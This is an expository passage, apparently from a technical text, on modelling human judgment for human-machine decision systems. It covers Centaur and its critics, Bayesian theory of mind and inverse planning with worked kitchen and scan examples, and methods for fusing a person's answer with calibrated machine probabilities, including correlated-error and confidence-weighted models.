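### Language models trained on human choices

Designers who have collected few answers themselves can also use data from other people's experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on such data. The data set, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The training took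 about five days on a single graphics processor and adjusted only the parameters added for it, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the originals. It counted errors only on the words that recorded people's choices.

Binz and colleagues trained the model on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.64. They also tested the model on tasks missing from the training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, one added a third slot machine, and one consisted of logical reasoning questions.

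| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The cognitive models were at a disadvantage in this comparison because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone in the training data. Researchers usually fit these models to each participant, as Namazova and colleagues note. The comparison is reasonable for predicting the answers of someone who is not in the training data, but it is less informative for someone whose record is long enough to fit a model individually.

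Centaur's size matters little for familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, and one with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur when it had enough added parameters to train. On eighteen new experiments, though, larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen beat the best general model that had no training on human choices. A small model may therefore be enough to predict new people's choices on a known task, but it is unreliable on a new one.

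Researchers can also use a large model to improve a simple one. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. Binz and colleagues began with a rule in which people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't, and found that people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The resulting model is readable and fits about as well as Centaur.

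### The dispute over Centaur

Several critics argue that Centaur succeeds without using information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, trace much of its advantage to patterns in a person's past choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on four tasks. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four when they deleted only the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J", and on two when they deleted everything except the choices.

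The choices-only result is the strongest evidence for a shortcut. The false instruction is weaker evidence, because the people in the records never received it, so a model that ignores it will predict their answers better. Centaur still did significantly better with the full text in every comparison. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the broader programme "is not refuted", but that Liu and Ding had done enough to "shift the burden of proof". Centaur's creators had not answered Live Science's questions by publication.

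Oh and Gobet provide a partial reply. They kept the choices but replaced the details of what people saw and what results they got with generic placeholders. Across 27 experiments, this destroyed 75.7 per cent of the information that their models had learned and made the predictions worse than chance. Choice history alone therefore can't explain how those models work, though the models tested were smaller relatives of Centaur.

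A model for joint inference can use a person's past choices if the system will have them when it makes its prediction. A radiologist who has cleared the last ten scans may well clear the next. But a model that relies mainly on such habits won't help with a new radiologist's first scan, and it won't identify the scans that an experienced radiologist is likely to misread.

Namazova and colleagues also object that Centaur predicts people's next choices better than it imitates them. They had it play a slot-machine game by itself, with its own earlier choices as the record. One machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Binz and colleagues had reported successful simulations of this kind, including a task where Centaur earned 54.1 points on average against people's 52.8.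 In the same task, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more rounds left, so similar total scores can conceal different behaviour. This weakness is acceptable in a system that only needs to predict the next answer, but it makes Centaur unsuitable for designers who want to rehearse a whole session with simulated users.

Other critics care mainly about explanation. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that accurate prediction doesn't explain how people think, and that Centaur behaves in highly implausible ways under simple changes to an experiment. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that nobody gave the written versions of the experiments to people. Participants often saw pictures or worked under time pressure, while Centaur read a description. A forecasting system doesn't need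 a theory of the mind, but this difference affects it directly, because a written summary of a scan may leave out the feature that misleads the person reading the scan.

### Validating a person model

Designers should test a person model on answers it has not seen, chosen to match how the system will be used. They should test it on new people if the system is for strangers, and on the same people's later answers if they will use it for years, since people change with experience. Log loss is a better measure than the share of answers predicted correctly because it penalises a model for being confidently wrong. Designers should compare the result with that of a simple alternative, such as the person's confusion matrix.

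A person's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. Designers can measure it by showing the person the same cases twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answers. Suppose someone reading scans gives their usual answer to each scan 90 per cent of the time. Their two readings will then agree on about 82 per cent of scans (0.9² + 0.1²). No model can be expected to predict more than 90 per cent of the answers or achieve a log loss below about 0.33, so a model with a log loss of 0.35 has little room to improve.

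Repeated answers are often unavailable, so Oh and Gobet propose estimating the ceiling from a trained network's score. On familiar experiments, eight of their models had losses between 0.51 and 0.54 despite large differences in size, as though they had reached a limit. They acknowledge that the limit may come from the training method rather than the people. A network's score shows that answers are at least that predictable, but a better network might improve on it.

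The average can also hide a model's failure on the cases that matter most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show disease, and the reader has the usual sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90. The reader will miss 10 diseased scans and raise 95 false alarms, so 895 answers will be right. A model that always predicts the correct diagnosis will predict 89.5 per cent of the reader's answers but none of the reader's 105 errors. Namazova and colleagues give a similar example from the slot-machine task. A model that predicts people will always repeat their last choice is right on most rounds but wrong whenever they switch.

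Designers need a separate score for the cases where the person errs. A model that gives every scan the same 0.105 chance of a reader error has a log loss of 0.11 on the scans the reader gets right and 2.25 on the errors. A useful model should lower the second figure without raising the first by much. Designers need both figures because a model could do well on the errors alone by predicting mistakes everywhere. They should also check that the predicted chances of error are calibrated.

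## Inferring what a person believes from what they see and do

A model trained on past answers predicts what a person will say when asked. Often nobody has asked, and the system knows only what the person could see and what they then did. A nurse who walks past a drug cabinet may think it is empty, and a driver who doesn't brake may not have noticed the cyclist. To estimate these beliefs, researchers model how beliefs and goals lead to actions, then use the model to infer beliefs and goals from the actions they observe. This approach is called Bayesian theory of mind ("theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others). Inferring the plan behind someone's actions is also known as inverse planning.

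### Running a model of action backwards

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, set out an influential version. They assume that a person sees whatever is in their line of sight, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then chooses actions that serve their goal at little cost, given those beliefs. Let s be the state of the world, o what the person sees, b₀ and b₁ their beliefs before and after seeing it, g their goal and a their action. An observer who sees the action then computes

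p(b₀, b₁, g, o, s | a) ∝ p(a | b₁, g) × p(b₁ | o, b₀) × p(o | s) × p(b₀, g, s).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination of beliefs, goal and state, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, what someone in that position would see, how they would revise their beliefs, and how likely they would then be to act as they did. Adding up the probabilities of all combinations that share a belief gives the probability of that belief.

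People don't always choose the best action, so the last step includes noise:

p(a | b, g) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′)).

Here U(a) is the benefit that someone with belief b and goal g would expect from action a, minus its cost, and the sum covers every available action a′. As in the slot-machine model, a higher β makes the choice less random, so an observer can conclude more from a single action.

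### Two cupboards

Suppose a person in a shared kitchen walks past the nearer of two cupboards and goes to the farther one. The near cupboard normally holds cups, and the far one always holds both cups and plates. Before the person moves, the observer thinks there is a 0.8 chance that they want a cup and a 0.2 chance that they want a plate. Whichever the person wants, the observer thinks there is a 0.9 chance that they believe the near cupboard is stocked and a 0.1 chance that they believe it is empty.

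Going straight to the far cupboard takes 4 seconds. Getting a cup from the near one takes 2 seconds, but opening it in vain and then going to the far one takes 6 seconds. Let U be minus the expected time in seconds, and let β = 1. Someone who wants a cup and believes the near cupboard is stocked will walk past it with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or 0.12. Anyone else will walk past it with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88.

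| Wants | Believes the near cupboard is | Prior | Chance of walking past | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Stocked | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.086 | 0.26 |
| Cup | Empty | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.070 | 0.21 |
| Plate | Stocked | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.159 | 0.48 |
| Plate | Empty | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.018 | 0.05 |

The probability that the person believes the near cupboard is empty has risen from 0.10 to 0.26, and the probability that they want a plate has risen from 0.20 to 0.53. But "wants a plate and thinks the near cupboard is stocked" is still 2.25 times as likely as "wants a cup and thinks the near cupboard is empty", because both explain the walk equally well.

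Knowing what the person has seen can separate their belief from their goal. If they looked into the near cupboard a minute ago and found it empty, their belief is no longer in doubt. The walk is then no evidence about their goal, and the probability that they want a plate falls back to 0.20. Their next action also helps. If they come back with a cup, and so presumably wanted one, the probability that they believed the near cupboard was empty rises to 0.45. The remaining 0.55 is the probability that they thought it was stocked and walked past anyway. An observer who assumed β = 2 would give the belief that it was empty a probability of 0.86 on the same evidence.

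### Agreement with human observers

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason about others in this way. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots and three possible food trucks, and rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In one scenario, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round a building, finds the Lebanese truck there and turns back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

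In the second experiment, 176 online participants saw only the path of someone searching for a food cart, and had to work out where three carts stood. They knew which food the person preferred and that the two better carts might be closed. The researchers compared the participants' average ratings with the full model, two versions with one part removed, and a statistical formula that used only features of the movement. The table gives the correlations for scenarios not used for fitting.

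| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Person always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement features only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement formula did about as well as the full model on beliefs, although it needed ten fitted weights and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters. It did much worse on desires and locations. The location result matters most for joint inference, because the observer in that task learned about the world from someone who could see more of it. A machine could similarly use a person's actions to learn about z, the information that only the person has, and so learn something about the true answer.

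These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy about the student's beliefs, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how rational others are. If so, a machine that matched human observers perfectly would make the same mistake.

### Correcting a faulty belief

A system that can estimate a mistaken belief can also try to correct it. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, call their method assistive state estimation. It changes what the person sees so that, after the person has misread it in their usual way, they arrive at the right belief. The method works as follows:

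1. The person attempts a task, then tells the system what they were trying to do.
2. The system computes how someone who knew the true state would act on that task.
3. It searches for a model of the person's belief updates under which their recorded actions would have been sensible.
4. In later tasks, it forms its own belief from the sensor data and shows the person the observation õ that minimises KL(b_machine(s) ‖ b_person(s | õ)). KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

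Step 1 removes one unknown, because if the goal is known, a poor action is evidence about the person's belief.

Twelve people tried the method on four tasks. For two of the tasks, the researchers specified the person's limitation in advance. Participants recognising a handwritten digit from one row of pixels at a time were 74.2 per cent accurate when shown the most informative rows, compared with 71.7 per cent when shown rows in random order. In a driving game with a delayed picture, the system showed a prediction of the current view, and players as a group stayed on the road significantly better.

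In the other two tasks, the system had to learn the limitation. One was a spacecraft-landing game in which players tend to let the craft tilt too far. The system learned that players perceived less tilt than the indicator showed, so it exaggerated the displayed tilt by a different amount for each player. Average tilt fell significantly. The assisted rounds always came last, so practice may explain part of the gain, although Reddy and colleagues found a sharp improvement when assistance began. The exaggeration could also backfire if a player learned to read the true tilt. The method assumes that the way people update their beliefs stays fixed, though the researchers report that adaptation tended to help in practice.

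Nobody measured what the real players believed, so their better performance is only indirect evidence of better beliefs. Simulated users' beliefs can be checked directly, and in a simulated house the method raised the typical probability that a user assigned to their true location from about 0.18 to 0.49. But the system had an exact model of these simulated users, which no system has of a real person.

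### Adding what the person says

A person's instructions and actions can each clarify a goal that the other leaves open. "Can you pass me the red key?" is ambiguous when there are three red keys, but less so if the speaker is walking towards a particular door. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that uses both kinds of evidence. It models the person as making a plan for both parties, carrying out their own part with some noise, and sometimes putting part of the plan into words. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be under each possible plan. The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible.

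The assistant must not treat its own actions as evidence about the person's goal. Otherwise, if it has stood still so far, it would infer that the person has a goal they need no help with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by having the assistant update its estimate of the goal only on what the person does and says.

CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 across 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors. The average was 0.55 when it used only the person's instruction and 0.31 when it used only their actions. One hundred human raters averaged 0.67. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 0.29, but that is weak evidence about current models. The test of helpfulness used a simulated person who planned in much the way that CLIPS assumes, so real people might benefit less. Both parties also saw the whole map, so CLIPS had to infer only the goal.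 A version for medicine or driving would also have to allow for false beliefs.

The cupboard example was easy because someone had already listed the goals, beliefs and costs. When nobody has done so, a language model can supply some of them. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes several hybrids that use language models this way, including BIP-ALM, which uses one to estimate how likely an action is under each hypothesis, and AutoToM, which draws the hypotheses and the model's structure from a wider range of sources. The paper points out that these systems still depend on assigning each piece of evidence to the right part of the calculation. For example, an object can be visible to someone without being relevant to the belief in question.

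The hybrid in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) accumulates these likelihoods over many steps and selects the hypothesis with the highest total. That is enough to answer a test question, but a joint system also needs the probabilities. In the kitchen example, the leading explanation had a probability of only 0.48. The accuracy of these probabilities also depends on the language model's own probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models, which have not been further trained as assistants, because these models' probabilities were more spread out.

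### One behaviour, many explanations

The tie between the two explanations in the kitchen illustrates a general problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that behaviour alone cannot determine someone's goals, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they value the future, all together. There are too many unknowns. With ten situations and two actions, a complete description of behaviour is ten numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each situation. Describing just the person's beliefs about which situation each action leads to takes 180 numbers.

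The ambiguity matters when the system plans to tell the person something. If the system says that the near cupboard is full of cups, the person will turn back if they had thought it was empty, but keep walking if they want a plate. The ambiguity is harmless if the system only predicts what the person will do next in familiar conditions, since all the explanations fit.

For the same reason, such changes can reveal which explanation is right. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that watching an optimal agent in a few well-chosen environments can remove much of the ambiguity about its goals. Another solution is to assume the goal. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed each server simply wants to win the game. With some further restrictions, the researchers could then recover the servers' beliefs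 about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. Economists often assume instead that people's beliefs are correct, which doesn't help a system meant to find mistaken beliefs.

These remedies all assume that the observer knows roughly how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including the person's biases and false beliefs. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because there is always a possible planner that produces that behaviour whatever the goal is. Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

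Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. Some of the shortest descriptions are absurd, such as a person who wants nothing and behaves this way regardless. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and reliably chooses the worst means of getting it. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language.

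They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rationality that it cannot get from observation. They add that people often agree on when someone is acting irrationally, so people must share some of these assumptions. The kitchen example assumes that people tend to avoid extra walking, which is hard to dispute, but it is much less clear what to assume about a radiologist who lingers over one part of a scan.

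### When the assumed rationality is wrong

Random noise is a poor model of systematic error, because more data can make the observer more confident in a false conclusion. Suppose the person in the kitchen knows that the near cupboard is stocked but fetches cups from the far one out of habit. After one trip, an observer using β = 1 assigns a probability of 0.45 to the person believing that the near cupboard is empty. After three trips, this probability rises to 0.98, because the model treats each trip as an independent slip, and three slips in a row are very unlikely.

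Errors of this kind can also distort estimates of what people want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a person who looks only a few steps ahead and so heads for a nearby reward without considering a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the person doesn't much value the larger reward. Across their simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

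How accurate does the model of the person have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. When actions vary continuously, a model that is almost exactly right in every situation can still lead to a very large error in the inferred goal. But the proof relies on a person whose behaviour departs from the model at precisely the actions on record, which is unlikely in practice. The encouraging result requires the probability of each action to change in a regular way as the goal changes (strictly, its logarithm must be strongly concave in the goal's parameters θ). Then

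expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model,

where c measures how strong that concavity is. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. For false beliefs about what actions lead to, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence in terms of the size of the mistake, though the bound is loose for people who plan far ahead. In simulations, and in a landing game with a model of behaviour built from ten real players, better models of the person gave better estimates of the goal.

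Hong and colleagues' work addresses the worry about small modelling errors but not Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because it assumes that only one goal fits the data best. Designers can test their assumptions more directly by interrupting some people to ask what they believe, then checking whether the system's probabilities for those beliefs are calibrated.

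## Combining the person's answer with the machine's probability

Once the person has answered, the system must decide how much the answer should change the machine's estimate. Kerrigan and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to derive a rule for this that requires only the person's confusion matrix and calibrated probabilities from the machine.

### The confusion-matrix rule

Let m stand for the machine's calibrated probabilities on a case. Bayes' theorem gives

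p(y | h, m) ∝ p(h | y, m) × p(y | m).

The last factor is the machine's own inference. The factor p(h | y, m) is the probability that the person gives answer h when the truth is y and the machine has produced exactly these probabilities. Estimating it separately for every possible m would take an enormous record. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore assume conditional independence at this point, which lets them drop m:

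p(y | h, m) ∝ p(h | y) × p(y | m).

p(h | y) is an entry in the person's confusion matrix. The system multiplies the machine's probability for each possible truth by the matching entry, then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to 1.

In the scan example, the machine gives disease a probability of 0.30. If the reader answers "disease", the joint probability is

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77.

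If the reader answers "clear", it is

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.06 / 0.69 = 0.09.

The 0.31 in the first calculation is the forecast, worked out earlier, that this reader will answer "disease".

If the system reports whichever answer is more probable, the reader's answer determines the report whenever the machine's probability of disease is between 0.11 and 0.82. Below 0.11, the joint probability of disease stays under one half even if the reader answers "disease", and above 0.82 it stays over one half even if the reader answers "clear".

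As described earlier, uncertainty about the reader's false alarm rate can change the result a good deal. Uncertainty about the reader's sensitivity has little effect when the answer is "disease". For any sensitivity from 0.58 to 0.92, the joint probability stays between 0.71 and 0.80. When the reader answers "clear", the same sensitivities give a probability of disease between 0.04 and 0.17, which is a wide range if "clear" means sending the patient home.

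### Why the machine's confidence matters

Errors in the machine's probabilities can also make the combined result wrong. Suppose an overconfident machine assigns a 0.05 probability of disease to a group of scans, 30 per cent of which show disease. When the reader answers "disease", the rule returns 0.30 instead of 0.77, so the combined conclusion wrongly follows the machine rather than the reader.

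Kerrigan and colleagues correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the classifier's top answer, so they could create classifiers with the same accuracy but different confidence. The combination's error rate approached the classifier's when the classifier was overconfident, and the person's when it was underconfident. A calibrated classifier gave a better combination than an overconfident or underconfident one, so two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ in how useful they are to the same person.

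Their main test used CIFAR-10H, the set of everyday photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they drew one human label at random. They fitted the rule on 5,000 photographs and tested it on 3,000 others. People alone were wrong 4.6 per cent of the time.

| Classifier | Error of machine alone | Combined, using labels only | Combined, using calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 11.3% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
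| ResNet-164 | 6.1% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| PreResNet-164 | 5.0% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Combining the human labels with even the weakest classifier, which had more than twice the human error rate, produced more accurate labels than the humans alone. But the gain almost disappears in the middle column, where the combination uses a confusion matrix for each party and ignores the machine's probabilities. Without those probabilities, the system can't distinguish disagreements where the machine's answer had a probability near 1 from those where it was little better than a guess, so it tends to choose the same party's answer every time.

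The gains were smaller on badly distorted photographs. With the VGG-19 classifier, the error rates at the mildest distortion were 10.0 per cent for people, 11.1 for the machine and 6.0 for the combination. At the strongest distortion they were 39.8, 22.1 and 19.6, and calibrating the machine's probabilities made no real difference.

When nobody knows the true answers, designers can still fit the rule with expectation-maximisation. This method estimates the probable truth of each case from provisional values of the confusion matrix and T, re-estimates those values from the probable truths, and repeats until the values settle. Kerrigan and colleagues found that this version also outperformed both the person and the machine, though it needed more human labels. The method relies even more heavily on conditional independence, because the pattern of agreement between the person and the machine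 is the only evidence of who is right.

### Evidence counted twice

Conditional independence fails when the person and the machine rely on the same evidence. Suppose a hypothesis starts at even odds, and both see a clue that favours it with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each also has a private clue that counts against it, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3.

| Evidence used | Odds in favour | Probability |
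|---|---|---|
| One party's clues (4 × 1/3) | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Both parties' conclusions, multiplied as if independent (1.33 × 1.33) | 1.78 | 0.64 |
| Every clue counted once (4 × 1/3 × 1/3) | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The evidence as a whole is against the conclusion, even though the person and the machine each lean slightly in favour of it. Multiplying their odds strengthens the case in favour because the independent formula counts the shared clue twice. Dividing by the shared clue's likelihood ratio of 4 corrects the result. Amin and colleagues study people who make the same mistake with a machine's advice (see how people use advice, below).

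Designers can't see the problem from the two figures of 0.57 alone, because 0.64 would be right if each party had instead reached 0.57 from a single private clue with a ratio of 1.33. To tell the two situations apart, they need to know where the evidence came from or check past cases.

A base rate is also shared evidence. Suppose 5 per cent of patients have a disease, and the person and the machine each have a separate clue with a likelihood ratio of 10. Each alone should reach a probability of 0.34. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of only 0.22, because it counts the low base rate twice. Counting it once gives the correct probability, 0.84. The confusion-matrix rule avoids this particular mistake because p(h | y) describes the person's answers among patients whose condition is known, so the base rate enters only through the machine's probability.

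If the person and the machine may make the same errors and the record is large enough, designers can partly account for this by estimating a separate confusion matrix for the person in each range of machine scores. Suppose the reader catches 80 per cent of diseased scans overall, but only 60 per cent of those that the machine scores around 0.30. A "clear" on such a scan should then lower the probability of disease to 0.16, rather than the 0.09 implied by the overall rate.

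Kerrigan and colleagues checked their own data for shared errors by measuring how much the person's label reveals about the machine's label once the true label is known. This quantity, conditional mutual information, is zero under conditional independence. It was only 0.03 to 0.04 for the undistorted photographs, but for VGG-19 on the distorted ones it rose from 0.12 at the mildest level to 0.31 at the strongest. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because this kind of estimate runs too high when errors are spread over many categories. Still, the assumption of conditional independence appears to be least accurate on the hardest pictures, where a second opinion is most needed.

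### A model with correlated errors

Steyvers and colleagues replace the assumption of independence with a correlation that they estimate from the data. Their model describes how a picture leads to a machine's probabilities, a person's label and a rating of low, medium or high confidence:

1. For each possible label, the model draws two hidden scores, one for the person and one for the machine. The true label gets higher scores on average, by an amount that reflects each party's skill. The two scores have a correlation ρ, so a picture of a dog that looks like a bear to the machine will tend to look like one to the person.
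2. A logistic curve turns each score into a confidence between 0 and 1, and the model rescales these to add up to 1. The machine's confidences are its output, so the system can observe them. The person's stay hidden.
3. The person chooses a label with some noise, as in the slot-machine model. The probability of each choice is proportional to exp(γ/τ), where γ is the hidden confidence in that label, so a smaller τ makes the choice less random.
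4. The person rates their confidence. An ordered probit, a standard model for ranked categories, places two cut-points on the hidden confidence to separate low from medium and medium from high. It adds noise, so a confidence close to a cut-point may produce either rating.

The system uses the model to infer unknown values from the observed answers. It knows the true labels of some pictures, but must infer the labels of new ones, along with the skills and the correlation. A sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many sets of values for all the unknowns, with more probable values appearing more often. If "bear" is the label of a new picture in 70 per cent of the draws, the joint probability of "bear" is 0.70. The discussion below of checking the joint system covers whether such probabilities are calibrated.

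### When a person adds more than a second machine

The model also yields a condition for complementarity in the strict sense that Steyvers and colleagues use, where a person and a machine must beat both two people and two machines. Let d_H and d_M be the skills of person and machine, meaning the distance between the average score of the true label and that of the others, in standard deviations. Under some simplifying assumptions, the combined skill r of a mixed pair is

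r² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ d_H d_M) / (1 − ρ²).

For two people with correlation ρ_HH, r² = 2d_H² / (1 + ρ_HH), and the formula for two machines has the same form. The pair with the largest r is the most accurate. When there are only two possible answers, a pair is right with probability Φ(r/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and one person or machine alone is right with probability Φ(d/√2).

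A machine with a skill of 2 answers 92 per cent of two-answer questions correctly. Adding a second machine of equal skill, whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the first's, raises accuracy to 94 per cent. Adding an equally skilled person with a correlation of 0.4 instead raises it to 95 per cent. At that same correlation, a less skilled person still raises accuracy more than the second machine does if they are right at least 87 per cent of the time alone. If the person and the first machine were uncorrelated, 72 per cent would be enough.

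The usual standard, beating the better party alone, is easier to meet. By the formula, r² exceeds the square of the better party's skill by an amount proportional to (k − ρ)², where k is the weaker party's skill divided by the stronger's. An ideal combination therefore beats the better party unless k equals ρ, in which case it only matches them. With the machine in this example and a correlation of 0.4, k equals ρ when the person is right 71 per cent of the time. In theory, an even weaker person could help again, because the system could use their scores to cancel errors that both parties share, but this would require a very accurate estimate of ρ.

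### The experiment with 4,800 images

Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, each distorted to four degrees, which made 4,800 images. Each of 145 people labelled 200 images, giving at least six answers per image. Five image classifiers also labelled the images, with four amounts of extra training on distorted pictures, so that some did worse than people and others better.

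The inferred correlation between a person and a machine was about 0.4, well below the correlation between two people or two machines. Mixed pairs did well compared with pairs of the same kind, especially on heavily distorted images. But across 320 comparisons, they were more accurate than both other kinds of pair only when the person and machine were fairly close in accuracy, as the formula predicts. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest classifier, sometimes improved accuracy less than adding a second person did.

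The researchers also removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. The error model in this table corrects for mistakes on particular labels, such as a habit of labelling bears as dogs.

| Version | Accuracy, mildest distortion | Accuracy, strongest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| No human confidence ratings | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| No error model | 92.7% | 72.2% |
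| No machine confidence | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| None of the three | 89.5% | 63.6% |

The machine's confidence mattered most, as in Kerrigan and colleagues' results. A three-level rating from the person helped about as much, statistically, as the error model, and it takes a few seconds to collect.

These figures are old and come from a single task, with ordinary online participants and classifiers designed between 2012 and 2017. The formula should carry over to other settings better than the numbers do. A modern classifier may be too far ahead of such participants for a human-machine pair to perform best. Its errors may also be more or less like theirs than a correlation of 0.4 suggests, so designers need to estimate the correlation for their own system. The model also assumes that everyone is equally skilled, because there were few answers per person. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human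 Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly and colleagues, 2025) develops a later model of this kind for several experts and applies it to two medical problems as well as to these images. The later model also estimates whether consulting another expert would be worthwhile.

### Learning the weights directly

A simpler approach adds log odds, which is equivalent to multiplying odds. In the scan example, the machine's probability of 0.30 is a log odds of −0.85. The reader's answer of "disease" adds ln 8, or 2.08, to give 1.23, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77, as before. Logistic regression also adds log odds, but it learns from past cases how much each party's answer should add.

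Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, use this version for a choice between options A and B:

log odds of A = β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M.

The size of x is a party's confidence, and x is positive if they chose A and negative if they chose B. The fitted weights β reflect how accurate each party is and how far their confidence can be trusted. Each additional person or machine adds another term.

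If the parties' errors overlap, fitting the weights jointly makes the weights smaller, which removes some of the double counting on average but doesn't correct every case. In the example with the shared clue, both parties lean in favour, so any positive weights will also give a conclusion in favour unless β₀ is negative. Reaching 0.31 would require an extra term that depends on both answers together.

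Yáñez and colleagues tested this kind of combination on BrainBench, a set of questions about the results of neuroscience studies. Each question shows two versions of a published abstract, one real and one with altered findings, and asks which is real. The test used 100 questions that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, had created from 2023 papers. After exclusions, there were 503 answers from 171 neuroscientists, who rated their confidence in each answer. The machnes were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. A model's answer was the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, and its confidence was the difference in perplexity between the two versions.

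Yáñez and colleagues divided the neuroscientists' confidence ratings into three levels and found that the neuroscientists were right 63 per cent of the time at low confidence, 67 per cent at medium and 82 per cent at high. Overall, they were right about 70 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the language models. Even so, adding a human improved any team of one, two or three language models, and pairing a language model with a human worked better than pairing it with a second language model. When the researchers used only the choices and ignored how confident each team member was, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one.

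Ignoring confidence did no harm on the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. It helped for pairs of machines, because the classifiers' probabilities were bunched near the top of the scale and so carried little information. Confidence weighting is therefore worth testing on past cases before designers rely on it.

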